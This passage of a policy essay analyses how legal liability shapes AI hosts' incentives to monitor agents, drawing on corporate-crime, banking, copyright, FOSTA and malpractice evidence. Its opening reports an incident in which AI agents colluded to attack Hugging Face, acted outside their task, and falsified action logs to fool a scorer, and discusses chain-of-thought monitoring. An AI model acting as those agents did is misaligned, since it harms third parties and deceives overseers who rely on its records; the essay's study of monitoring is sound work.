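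The agents wrote openly about all this. One reacted to the message board with "We've found other agents!" They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. METR also found that many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions to fool the scorer. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, which all appear to have been small tests. Yet the agents showed little interest in changing their chains of thought. A monitor that read only the action log would have relied on a record that some agents had learned to alter, while the reasoning still described what they were doing.

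Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher who took part, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. That makes the case encouraging for chain-of-thought monitoring, but also an easy one. Monitoring is harder if a model expects somebody to read its reasoning and wants to hide from them. Even in this case, the investigators had to give much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable, and their automated search missed some of the false entries.

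### What OpenAI changed, and why

After the breach, OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its leading models. It aims to cover every internal use in which a model has tools. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company now looks much more closely at the agents' reasoning and the tools they use.

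OpenAI also now expects staff who receive a page to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the test had continued because the people on call did not think they needed to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents were so explicit, but OpenAI developed the monitor after it knew what had happened. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. The claim also leaves out how many false alarms the monitor would have raised over the same period, so it is hard to know whether staff would have taken the page seriously.

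The changes reached customers in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system, based on the one OpenAI uses internally, that monitors every external use of Astra involving tools. OpenAI says this takes "significant" computing but gives no figure.

No court had held OpenAI liable when the company made these changes, and the lawsuits over the breach are still undecided. The law also did not clearly require OpenAI to report the incident. Küsters thinks the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

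OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring because the breach was a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It also had other reasons to act. The agents had attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and reached stored passwords and keys, so the company was protecting itself as well as others. It wanted to release Astra, and its internal safety policy required stronger safeguards for a model with such advanced hacking skills, even before release. It also needed to repair its reputation with customers and regulators.

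Fear of liability may also have contributed. A company that expects to be accused of carelessness has good reason to improve its monitoring before a court examines it. We can't separate that motive from the others using the public record, so the episode is weak evidence about the effects of liability. It does show that a large developer can expand its monitoring quickly without a court judgment, at least after a public failure.

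An independent host of Kimi would feel less of this pressure, because it would have no new model to release and a break-in at the supplier would not harm its own systems. Liability could therefore make more difference to that host than to OpenAI.

Public pressure also had a limited effect on OpenAI. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released Astra despite considerable scrutiny of the model's lower monitorability, including from a US senator. OpenAI knew the model was harder to monitor and paid for more monitoring of it.

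## How monitoring can add to a host's liability

The best evidence of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face came from the agents' transcripts, which OpenAI had stored. A company that had kept no transcripts would have been harder to blame. Similarly, if the host of Kimi reads and keeps its models' reasoning, it can prevent some break-ins, but victims can more easily prove the ones that still happen.

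The condition for profitable monitoring, q × d × L > C, treated the host's chance of paying for harm as fixed. If monitoring changes that chance from q₀ to q₁, the host monitors only if

q₀ × L > C + q₁ × (1 − d) × L

The left side is the damages the host expects to pay without monitoring. The right side is the cost of monitoring plus the expected damages for harm that monitoring fails to prevent.

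Suppose again that the host's models cause $10 million of harm a month. Without monitoring, the host has a 40% chance of paying for any given harm, so it expects to lose $4 million. Monitoring costs $2 million and reduces the harm to $4 million, so it saves the host money only if the chance of paying for the remaining harm is below 50%. If the logs raise that chance to 60%, the host expects to pay $2.4 million in damages on top of the $2 million for monitoring. That total is $400,000 more than it would expect to lose without monitoring, even though monitoring prevents $6 million of harm.

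Monitoring can also make a host less likely to have to pay damages. In a negligence case, a host that monitors well can show that it took reasonable care. Whether monitoring raises or lowers a host's liability overall depends on the legal rule and on how much a victim could prove without the host's records.

### Why higher damages may not help

In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) identified this problem in companies whose employees commit crimes. A company that monitors its staff deters some offences, but it also makes the remaining offences easier to detect, and the company is liable for them.

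Arlen and Kraakman (1997) give an example in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each offence, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The company now expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. It will therefore not monitor, and a larger fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

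Higher damages would work better on the host in the first example. If courts doubled them, the host would expect to lose $8 million without monitoring and $6.8 million with it, so it would monitor. But suppose victims could rarely trace an attack without the host's logs, so the host had only a 20% chance of paying if it didn't monitor. It would then expect to pay $2 million in damages without monitoring and $2.4 million with it, plus the cost of monitoring. Doubling the damages would widen that gap. Liability therefore gives hosts the weakest reason to monitor for harms that victims can't discover on their own.

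Companies have good reason to worry that their own records could be used against them. Arlen and Kraakman describe how the US government built a case against Princeton Newport, a securities firm, using the firm's trading records and taped phone calls. A firm that tapes its brokers to prevent fraud may also be creating evidence that prosecutors can use against it.

They distinguish such "policing measures" from "preventive measures", which make misconduct harder or less rewarding without making it easier to detect. Strict liability gives a company good reason to take preventive measures, because the company keeps all the savings. For an AI host, these would include choosing a better aligned model or limiting what an agent can log in to. The threat of damages could therefore encourage a host to choose a safer model but discourage it from reading that model's reasoning.

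A broker who knows his employer is taping his calls may behave better because he fears dismissal or prison. The comparison with employees is limited because an AI agent cannot be jailed, so monitoring prevents harm mainly when the host stops the agent in time or uses what it finds to improve its safeguards. If the host reads the log a day after a break-in, it produces evidence without having prevented the harm. Checking risky commands before they run reduces the damage the host could be sued for. Liability may therefore encourage hosts to block commands instantly rather than carry out the slower investigations that reveal how an attack worked.

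### What a host has to know

Two early internet cases show how a knowledge test can penalise a company for monitoring content. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York ruled that CompuServe, an online service, was not liable for defamatory statements in a newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the newsletter and had no reason to know about the statements. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court treated Prodigy, a rival service, as the publisher of a user's defamatory posts because it had content rules and screened posts for offensive language. Congress reversed the *Prodigy* result in 1996 with Section 230, which may not protect an AI host's own output.

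Copyright law has a different solution, a safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 for platforms that store users' material. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that to qualify, a platform that knows particular material infringes copyright, or is aware of facts that make this apparent, must remove it quickly. The platform must also act on copyright owners' notices and have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts.

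The Act does not require the platform to monitor. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the platform loses its protection only if it knows about specific infringements, because a rule based on general suspicion would force it to search for them. A platform that chooses to monitor must act on everything it recognises as infringing, when it could otherwise have waited for complaints.

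The Supreme Court ruled in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, that wilful blindness can count as knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Neither carelessness nor awareness of a risk is enough. By that standard, a host that never bought a monitor would probably not be wilfully blind, but one that received an alert about a customer and then switched off monitoring for that account might be.

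Companies can also avoid responsibility by giving up control. In 2001, a federal appeals court found that Napster, a music-sharing service, was probably liable, partly because it had failed to police its central index of songs. Two successors, Grokster and StreamCast, offered software that worked without a central index, so they could not control what users shared. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 2005 because they had promoted the software for infringement. Their failure to develop filters counted against them, but the Court said it would not have made them liable by itself. An AI host could similarly give up control by leaving logs and tools on its customers' machines.

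### *Cox v. Sony*

The Supreme Court made knowledge much less important in copyright law on March 25, 2026, when it decided *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet access provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. Over two years, Cox closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

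According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, all nine justices found that Cox was not liable for contributing to the infringement. Seven joined an opinion that requires a copyright owner to prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve customers while knowing that some will infringe is not enough.

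The ruling makes monitoring less risky, because a provider does not become liable just by finding out what its users are doing. But it also gives the provider little reason to act on what it finds. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but objected that internet providers would no longer face any realistic prospect of liability, even if they knew about infringement and did nothing to stop it. She thought this made the safe harbour obsolete, since providers would have no reason to meet its conditions. Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. The maker of a video recorder can't tell which buyers will break the law, but a service provider can find out that a customer is breaking it and stop serving them.

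In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the Court's decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when their users infringe copyright. The decision may give a host little protection when its model produces the copy, since a claimant could argue that the host infringed directly. The Court did not rule on vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to stop.

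*Cox* would not decide the hacked supplier's negligence claim either. That claim depends partly on what the host should have known, so ignorance is no defence if a reasonable host would have monitored. But a host that monitored can still be in a worse position than one that didn't. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a cybersecurity test continue after an alert, and a claimant could cite that decision as evidence of carelessness. If OpenAI had had no alerts, the claimant would have had to argue that it should have had them.

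A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* worries that negligence rules could discourage AI companies from producing evidence of risk. If a company tests a model, finds a danger and releases it anyway, the test result can help prove its negligence. The commenter thinks discouraging such evidence is especially harmful while there is no agreement on what careful AI companies should do.

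### The European rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for illegal material stored by a user if the service doesn't know about the material, or removes it promptly after finding out. In a claim for damages, being aware of facts that made the illegality apparent also counts as knowledge.

Article 7 addresses the problem in the Prodigy case. A service does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal material, as long as it does so diligently and in good faith, but it still has to remove what it finds. Article 8 bars authorities from imposing a general duty to monitor users' information, though they can order a service to deal with specific illegal material.

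Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) warned in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* that cloud AI providers might prefer to "play dumb". They were writing before the DSA, about the E-Commerce Directive, which gave hosts similar protection but had no equivalent of Article 7. Under that law, a provider that monitored its customers might learn of illegal activity and have to stop it, or might seem too active to count as a neutral host. The EU's highest court eased the second concern in 2021 by ruling that YouTube did not become an active participant merely by using technology to detect copyright infringement.

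AI hosts may not qualify for this protection. Javadi and colleagues doubted that they would, because an AI provider does more than store its customers' data. The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user has provided, at that user's request. A price list that the retailer uploads would fit that definition, but the command that Kimi writes to break into the supplier's server doesn't fit it well, because the host's machines generated it. The American copyright safe harbour for hosting has a similar limit, since it covers material that users store on a service.

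If courts take that view, an AI host never had a safe harbour for its output, so it can't lose one by monitoring. It also could not use Article 8 to resist a law requiring it to monitor that output. Choosing not to monitor might still keep damaging evidence out of court.

Privacy law gives a European host another reason not to monitor. Javadi and colleagues explain that a provider that decides to monitor for misuse probably becomes responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for the personal data it uses to do so. If any of the data is sensitive, such as health data, they think the provider would need people's explicit consent to use it. But the provider may not be able to find out whose consent it needs without first reading the data.

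Javadi and colleagues suggest starting with less intrusive signs of misuse, such as sudden changes in how often a customer uses a service. Providers already collect some of this information for billing, and summary figures are less likely to count as personal data. Such signs might reveal mass surveillance by a customer but would be unlikely to reveal a single login with a stolen password. They note that a law requiring monitoring, with proper safeguards, could give providers a legal basis for more intrusive checks.

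### Chat logs in court

In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The order covered even conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty under the order to keep new conversations ended that September.

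In November 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. A host that stores its customers' conversations may therefore have to give a claimant many of them, including many from people who have no part in the dispute.

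The preservation order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, under which the host keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after responding. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want such terms, since a host can't leak or hand over data it no longer has. But the terms also reduce the host's legal exposure. If the retailer's agent had run under such an agreement, the supplier could not have obtained the agent's reasoning from the host.

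A host can still monitor under a zero-retention contract. It can run an activation probe or a second model while the request is in memory, block a dangerous command and keep only a score. But without stored transcripts, it can't later reconstruct an attack that took place over several weeks, or test an improved monitor on sessions the old one missed. METR needed stored transcripts to work out how OpenAI's agents had cooperated.

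American rules on evidence make it safer for a host never to keep logs than to keep and delete them. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal court can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company. A host that never kept a log generally has nothing to preserve. The EU's presumption of a defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence comes closer to removing this advantage, but the supplier couldn't use it because it is a business.

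### When the law orders a host to search

A legislature could require hosts to monitor customers, whether or not monitoring saves the hosts money. In the United States, such a law might conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict private companies that act on their own initiative. If a host chooses to read a customer's logs, finds plans for a cyberattack and sends them to the police, prosecutors can usually use them. But if a statute forces the host to search, the customer can argue that the host acted as an agent of the state and needed a warrant. A court that agreed might exclude the evidence from a criminal trial, so the law could make some criminals harder to convict.

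Federal law avoids this problem for child sexual abuse material. It requires online providers to report such material when they learn of it, but expressly does not require them to look for it. This has helped prosecutors persuade courts that the providers' scans are private searches.

Encouraging hosts to search may also make their searches subject to the Fourth Amendment. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that required railways to test staff for drugs after serious accidents and allowed them to test in other situations. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and had made clear that it wanted railways to test and to share the results. A safe harbour that rewarded hosts for monitoring and expected them to pass their findings to the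 police could have the same effect.

The Court nevertheless allowed the railway tests without warrants because their purpose was safety, not ordinary law enforcement. In *Ferguson v. Charleston* (2001), it ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given the results to the police without the patients' consent. A duty to check agents' commands to prevent damage would therefore be easier to defend than a duty to search customers' conversations for crimes. An unconstitutional search would have little effect on the supplier's own lawsuit, because courts exclude the resulting evidence mainly in criminal cases.

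### Making it pay to look

The table applies several possible rules to the host in the first example. The host's chance of paying is 40% without monitoring and 60% with it, unless the rule changes that. The figures include the $2 million cost of monitoring but not the cost of storing logs.

| Rule | Monthly cost without monitoring | Monthly cost with monitoring | Does the host monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
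| Strict liability for the harm | $4 million | $4.4 million | No |
| Strict liability, and every host must keep logs | $6 million | $4.4 million | Yes |
| No liability for hosts that monitor to a set standard | $4 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Arlen and Kraakman's two levels of penalty | $10 million | $6 million | Yes |

Under strict liability, a host is liable for harm whether or not it knew about the danger, which removes the problem the LessWrong commenter described. But a victim still has to prove that the host's model caused the harm, and the host's logs make that easier. Arlen and Kraakman find that the incentive not to monitor can arise under strict liability too, so switching from negligence would solve only part of the problem.

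If hosts had a duty to keep logs, and victims could obtain them even if the host had never read them, a host would gain nothing by not reading them. In the example, the host would then have a 60% chance of paying whether or not it monitored, and monitoring would save it $1.6 million. But hosts would have to store the conversations of banks, hospitals and millions of other customers who had done nothing wrong, and zero-retention contracts would have to end or change. A law could limit the damage to privacy by covering only agents' tool calls and the reasoning that led to them, and by setting a short storage period.

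A safe harbour for hosts that monitor is cheaper for them and more likely to win political support, but it leaves victims to bear the remaining $4 million of harm. It also gives a host no reason to take further precautions or turn away risky customers once it has met the standard. The standard would have to be good, because hosts would aim to meet it as cheaply as possible. Arlen and Kraakman warn that companies will monitor too little if a court sets the duty too low, and too much if the duty is too high. They think courts can judge a tape recorder more easily than the effort of the people who listen to the tapes. Similarly, a court could confirm that a host had installed a monitor, but would find it harder to tell whether the alert threshold was sensible or whether staff took the alerts seriously.

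Arlen and Kraakman prefer to combine a duty to monitor with strict liability. A company pays a high penalty if it fails to monitor, investigate or report, and a lower one if it does all three, though still enough to cover the full expected cost of the harm. In the example, the first host would pay $2.50 for each dollar of harm that a victim traced to it, to make up for the 60% of harm for which it never pays. The second would pay about $1.67. Each host would then expect to bear the full cost to society, including the cost of any monitoring, so it would save money by monitoring and by preventing further harm.

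American federal sentencing guidelines have used parts of this approach since 1991 by reducing fines for companies with compliance programmes. Arlen and Kraakman concluded, however, that the guidelines did not give companies the right incentives to monitor and report. Their approach works better with fines than with ordinary damages, because if a court reduced the damages that a careful host owed, the supplier would lose part of its compensation. A legislature could instead make every host compensate its victims and also fine those that hadn't monitored. In the example, an expected fine of just over $400,000 a month would change the host's decision.

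The government could impose such a fine before any accident happens. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that it could inspect companies' monitoring and penalise failures even when it has found no misconduct. This would be useful for hosts too small to pay for a disaster, since they could still afford the penalty for not having a monitor.

Hosts need a separate incentive to report, because they decide whether to report after the harm has happened. If a host discovers the $200,000 break-in and the supplier has a 40% chance of tracing it without help, the host expects to pay $80,000 if it stays silent, but pays $200,000 if it reports. To make silence the worse choice, the law would have to charge a host caught concealing the break-in more than $500,000.

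The law could also protect the reports themselves. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had some form of privilege for companies' environmental audits, which kept the results out of certain legal proceedings. Arlen and Kraakman object that such a privilege can also protect the guilty employees. They are also skeptical of letting prosecutors use a company's report against its employees but not against the company, because they doubt that companies would trust the authorities to ignore what the report revealed.

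Aviation has a narrower system. Pilots can report safety problems to NASA in confidence, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't use the reports to penalise them. It also generally doesn't impose a penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar system for AI could protect a host that reported a break-in it had stopped, but still let the supplier sue over one that succeeded. It could also protect the report but not the underlying logs, so that a host couldn't hide evidence by attaching it to a report.

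## What happened when banks and internet platforms were made responsible

There are no data yet on how AI hosts respond to liability, because the first lawsuits over rogue agents are still undecided. The nearest evidence comes from banks that must report suspicious payments, internet platforms that must remove certain material, and doctors whose patients can sue them. In each case, it matters whether monitoring increased, whether harm fell, what lawful activity was lost and whether the harmful activity moved elsewhere.

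### Banks and suspicious payments

An American bank has to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when a payment looks like money laundering. The government can fine a bank for missing a crime but not for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how this one-sided penalty can make the reports useless.

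In the model, the bank checks each payment and gets an imperfect signal of whether the payment is laundering. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of a bank's 10,000 payments are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. It flags 90 of the criminal payments and 990 of the legal ones. If the bank reports only the flagged payments, one report in 12 is about a real crime, and investigators know where to concentrate. The other 10 criminal payments are among the 8,920 that look clean.

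The bank will report the clean-looking payments too if

β₀ × I₀ × F > c

Here β₀ is the chance that a clean-looking payment is laundering (10 in 8,920), I₀ is the chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank didn't report, F is the fine, and c is the cost of filing a report. If a report costs $50 and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering, the tipping point is a fine of about $892,000. Above that, the bank reports all 10,000 payments, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported none. A fine can also be too low. If checking a payment costs $1, the bank won't check any payments unless the fine is above about $14,000.

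Prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first and then fall. Takáts concludes that fines should be lower when laundering is more harmful, because the government will investigate harder and a bank that misses something is more likely to be caught. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, raising the cost of a report to $100 would double the tipping point to almost $1.8 million.

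American figures up to 2004 fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, and FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports to protect themselves. But these figures are national totals for only a few years, and the attacks of September 2001 changed what investigators worked on, so the fines may not explain the decline.

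Filings have kept growing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Investigators do use them:

- About 12% of the criminal investigations that the federal tax authority opened in 2025 began with a filing from a bank or other business, usually a suspicious activity report.
- In five FBI programmes, about 20,000 of the year's reports named someone under investigation. That is roughly 0.4% of the total, though other agencies use the reports too, and some may become useful later.
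- In a survey for GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72% of staff at six law enforcement agencies said they had used bank reports between 2015 and 2018. GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

These figures don't show how many criminals would have escaped without the reports. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely don't collect data on how they use the reports or whether the reports affect case outcomes. GAO has also found that agencies looked at only about 5.4% of the cash transaction reports filed between 2014 and 2023. But banks file those automatically for cash transactions above $10,000, so the low figure is weak evidence of how often agencies use reports based on suspicion.

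Italian data give a better test of whether pressure on banks produces useful reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) covers 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which the authorities inspected 325. After an inspection, a bank filed about 18% more reports than similar uninspected banks. Reports that the authorities rated as high-risk also increased, so the banks weren't just filing more low-value reports. The effect came from inspections that led to action, which could be as mild as a letter of reprimand. Inspectors did not choose banks at random, so the researchers had to match banks by size, region and past reporting. A high-risk rating also does not mean that the report led to a conviction.

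dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a gloomier conclusion about the same country. They looked at 2009 to 2012, after Italy had told banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk and less on fixed criteria. False reports probably increased and missed crimes probably fell, though the researchers inferred the missed crimes from a model because nobody can count laundering that nobody noticed. Both findings could be right, since one is about inspecting individual banks and the other is about a change in the rules for all of them. If so, inspecting how hosts monitor, as Arlen and Kraakman suggested for companies, may work better than threatening them with huge penalties.

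Banks also protected themselves by dropping customers. In a 2018 report, GAO estimated that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money laundering risks. Some of those customers may have been criminals, but a bank can close an account without proving that. FinCEN has partly accepted that banks put too much effort into small risks. Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) describes a rule proposed in April that is meant to let banks give low risks less attention.

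It is unclear whether the rules have reduced laundering overall, and some of it seems to have moved. University of Colorado Boulder's *Research sheds light on unintended consequences of money laundering regulations* (2026) describes work co-authored by economist Alessandro Peri on how tighter rules in one part of the world can cause laundering to take hold elsewhere and in other forms.

### Copyright and automated filters

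American platforms keep their copyright safe harbour partly by removing material when a copyright owner sends a valid notice. This led to a great deal of monitoring, most of it by software. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) found that some large platforms and copyright owners process notices with automated systems that leave little room for human judgement. A few platforms had gone further and replaced notices with filters, which can check material before anyone complains.

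The researchers also examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests made over six months in 2013, almost all of them sent to Google's web search. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reports that 28.4% raised clear questions about their validity. In 4.2%, the page didn't contain the work named in the complaint. If the sample was representative, about 4.5 million requests targeted the wrong page. A questionable request wasn't necessarily wrong, since some were doubtful only on technical grounds or because the use might have been lawful.

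A critique on a University of Akron blog objects that the researchers checked only 1,826 requests, that it isn't clear how they chose them, and that the results apply to one search engine. A random sample of that size would put the 28.4% figure within about two percentage points of the truth, so the first objection is not serious. The other two are stronger. Google receives unusually many automated notices, and a small forum that gets a few letters a year may have a very different error rate.

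YouTube's Content ID system compares each upload with a library of files that copyright owners have supplied. Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on the system. Content ID made over 700 million claims against videos in the first half of 2021, according to YouTube's first transparency report. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won about 60% of those disputes, so the system made at least 2.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably higher, because many people don't bother to dispute a claim or are afraid to. A small platform can't spend $100 million, so a duty to filter would favour the companies that already have filters.

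The evidence on piracy is mixed, because users can move to other sites. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), studied British court orders that made internet providers block piracy sites. Users went to other piracy sites when the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, but piracy fell and people used legal services more when the providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. Blocking by internet providers differs from takedown, but the result suggests that making one host of Kimi responsible would achieve little if the other hosts were not.

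### FOSTA

In April 2018, Congress removed part of platforms' immunity under Section 230 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). FOSTA let victims and state prosecutors bring some claims that Section 230 had blocked, and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution.

Some platforms reacted before the law took effect. In March 2018, Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section in the United States, including ads for ordinary dates, and said it couldn't risk its other services. Reddit banned several forums about paid sex the same week. Craigslist's decision shows that a company may find it cheaper to close a service than to monitor it, especially if the service earns little.

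Prosecutors brought charges under FOSTA's new criminal provision only once in three years, according to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021). Filter's *Federal Watchdog* identifies the case as the June 2020 indictment of the operator of CityXGuide, an advertising site. No court had awarded civil damages under that provision either, according to the GAO findings quoted in Techdirt's *As Everyone Rushes To Change Section 230* (2021). Prosecutors told GAO that the law was new and that older laws on racketeering and money laundering already worked well. Reason points out that the government had seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex ads, before FOSTA became law, and that five of the next six prosecutions of such sites didn't rely on FOSTA.

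The closures therefore had little to do with court judgments. A law with severe penalties and unclear scope can change what companies do before anyone enforces it. Host liability could likewise lead hosts to monitor, which would be encouraging, but the worry is that they would close services instead, as Craigslist did.

There is no good evidence that FOSTA reduced trafficking. Backpage was seized in the same month that FOSTA became law, so their effects are hard to separate. GAO found that together they led many site operators to move their platforms overseas, and prosecutors said their own work had become harder.

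Evidence on how FOSTA affected sex workers' safety is weak but mostly points to harm. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) reports critics' view that the law inadvertently harmed sex workers, who had used websites to find and check clients. In *Erased* (2020), a survey by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, about a third of online respondents reported more violence from clients. The respondents were not a random sample, and there was no comparison group. *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2017) studied the opposite change, the spread of Craigslist's "erotic services" section from city to city, and estimated that it cut the female murder rate by about 17%. That is surprisingly large, given that sex workers make up a small share of recorded female murder victims. Closing such a site also may not simply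 reverse the effect of opening it.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image posted without the consent of the person shown. The platform must also remove known identical copies. Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026) reports that the duty took effect on May 19, 2026, and that the FTC sent warning letters. FTC (2026) announced a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act, and FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) says the agency is checking compliance.

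There are no published results yet on how many images platforms have removed, how quickly, or how many of the requests were false. The penalties suggest that platforms may remove too many. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to the National Law Review, while a platform that removes a lawful image because of a mistaken request is protected. If keeping a picture online is worth $1 to the platform, it gains by removing the picture whenever the chance of a full penalty is above about one in 53,000. Takáts found the same imbalance in banking, where it led to useless reports instead of lost pictures.

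The duty is much narrower than the one a bank faces, because the victim identifies the image and software can find exact copies. If the Act reduces harm without removing much lawful material, it will be evidence for specific duties that start with a complaint. That result would be weaker evidence about a duty to notice a break-in that nobody has reported.

### Doctors and malpractice

A host whose model breaks into a server is more like a doctor who botches an operation than like a bank, because the doctor is liable for her own conduct rather than a customer's. Hospitals also record deaths and injuries, so researchers can compare outcomes as well as precautions.

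Liability seems to make doctors provide a small amount of extra care that protects them from lawsuits but doesn't measurably help patients. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, compared elderly heart patients in American states that had and hadn't limited malpractice liability. Limits such as caps on damages reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers can't sue for malpractice but their families can. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, again without measurable harm to patients.

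Other studies find that liability improves safety. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) looked at five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005. Preventable hospital injuries gradually became more common there than in other states. The earlier studies may have missed this because they focused on serious outcomes such as death, or because safety takes years to decline.

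The effect also depends on who pays. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) found that complications in childbirth rose after states capped damages, but fell in states that stopped patients from collecting the whole award from any one of the parties at fault. That second reform left more of the cost with the doctor who had made the decisions. This is a reason to be careful about making a wealthy AI host pay for the carelessness of a retailer or Moonshot.

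Malpractice law also gives an empirical estimate of q, the chance that a wrongdoer pays. *Relation Between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) matched New York hospital records with legal claims and estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had filed one. Doctors are also usually insured at prices that depend more on their specialty and location than on their own record. These incentives are weak, yet studies still find some effect on safety. q might be even lower for a host whose victims never learn that an AI was involved.

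Courts can change what doctors do by changing the standard of care. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, studied states that began to judge doctors by national practice instead of local custom. In those states, the gap between local and national rates of various treatments and tests shrank by 30% to 50%, but patients' health didn't change. A court or regulator that set a standard for monitoring AI could probably get hosts to follow it, but any gain in safety would depend on how good the standard was.

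Liability doesn't seem to have driven many doctors away. Hyman, Silver and colleagues (2015), in *Does Tort Reform Affect Physician Supply?*, found no evidence that Texas gained doctors because of the strict caps on malpractice damages it adopted in 2003. Doctors have local patients and state licences, which make it hard to move.

### How an AI host differs

The table compares what each party has to recognise and what its mistakes cost it.

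| Party | What it must recognise | Cost of missing it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | A payment that looks criminal | A fine | Staff time, perhaps a lost customer |
| Platform with a copyright filter | A copy of a known work | Damages | A dispute with an uploader |
| Platform under the Take It Down Act | An image the victim has identified | Up to $53,088 | Almost nothing |
| Doctor | An illness or a surgical risk | Damages, mostly insured | An unnecessary test, for which somebody else often pays |
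| AI host under host liability | A harmful act among millions of commands | Damages | An interrupted task for a paying customer |

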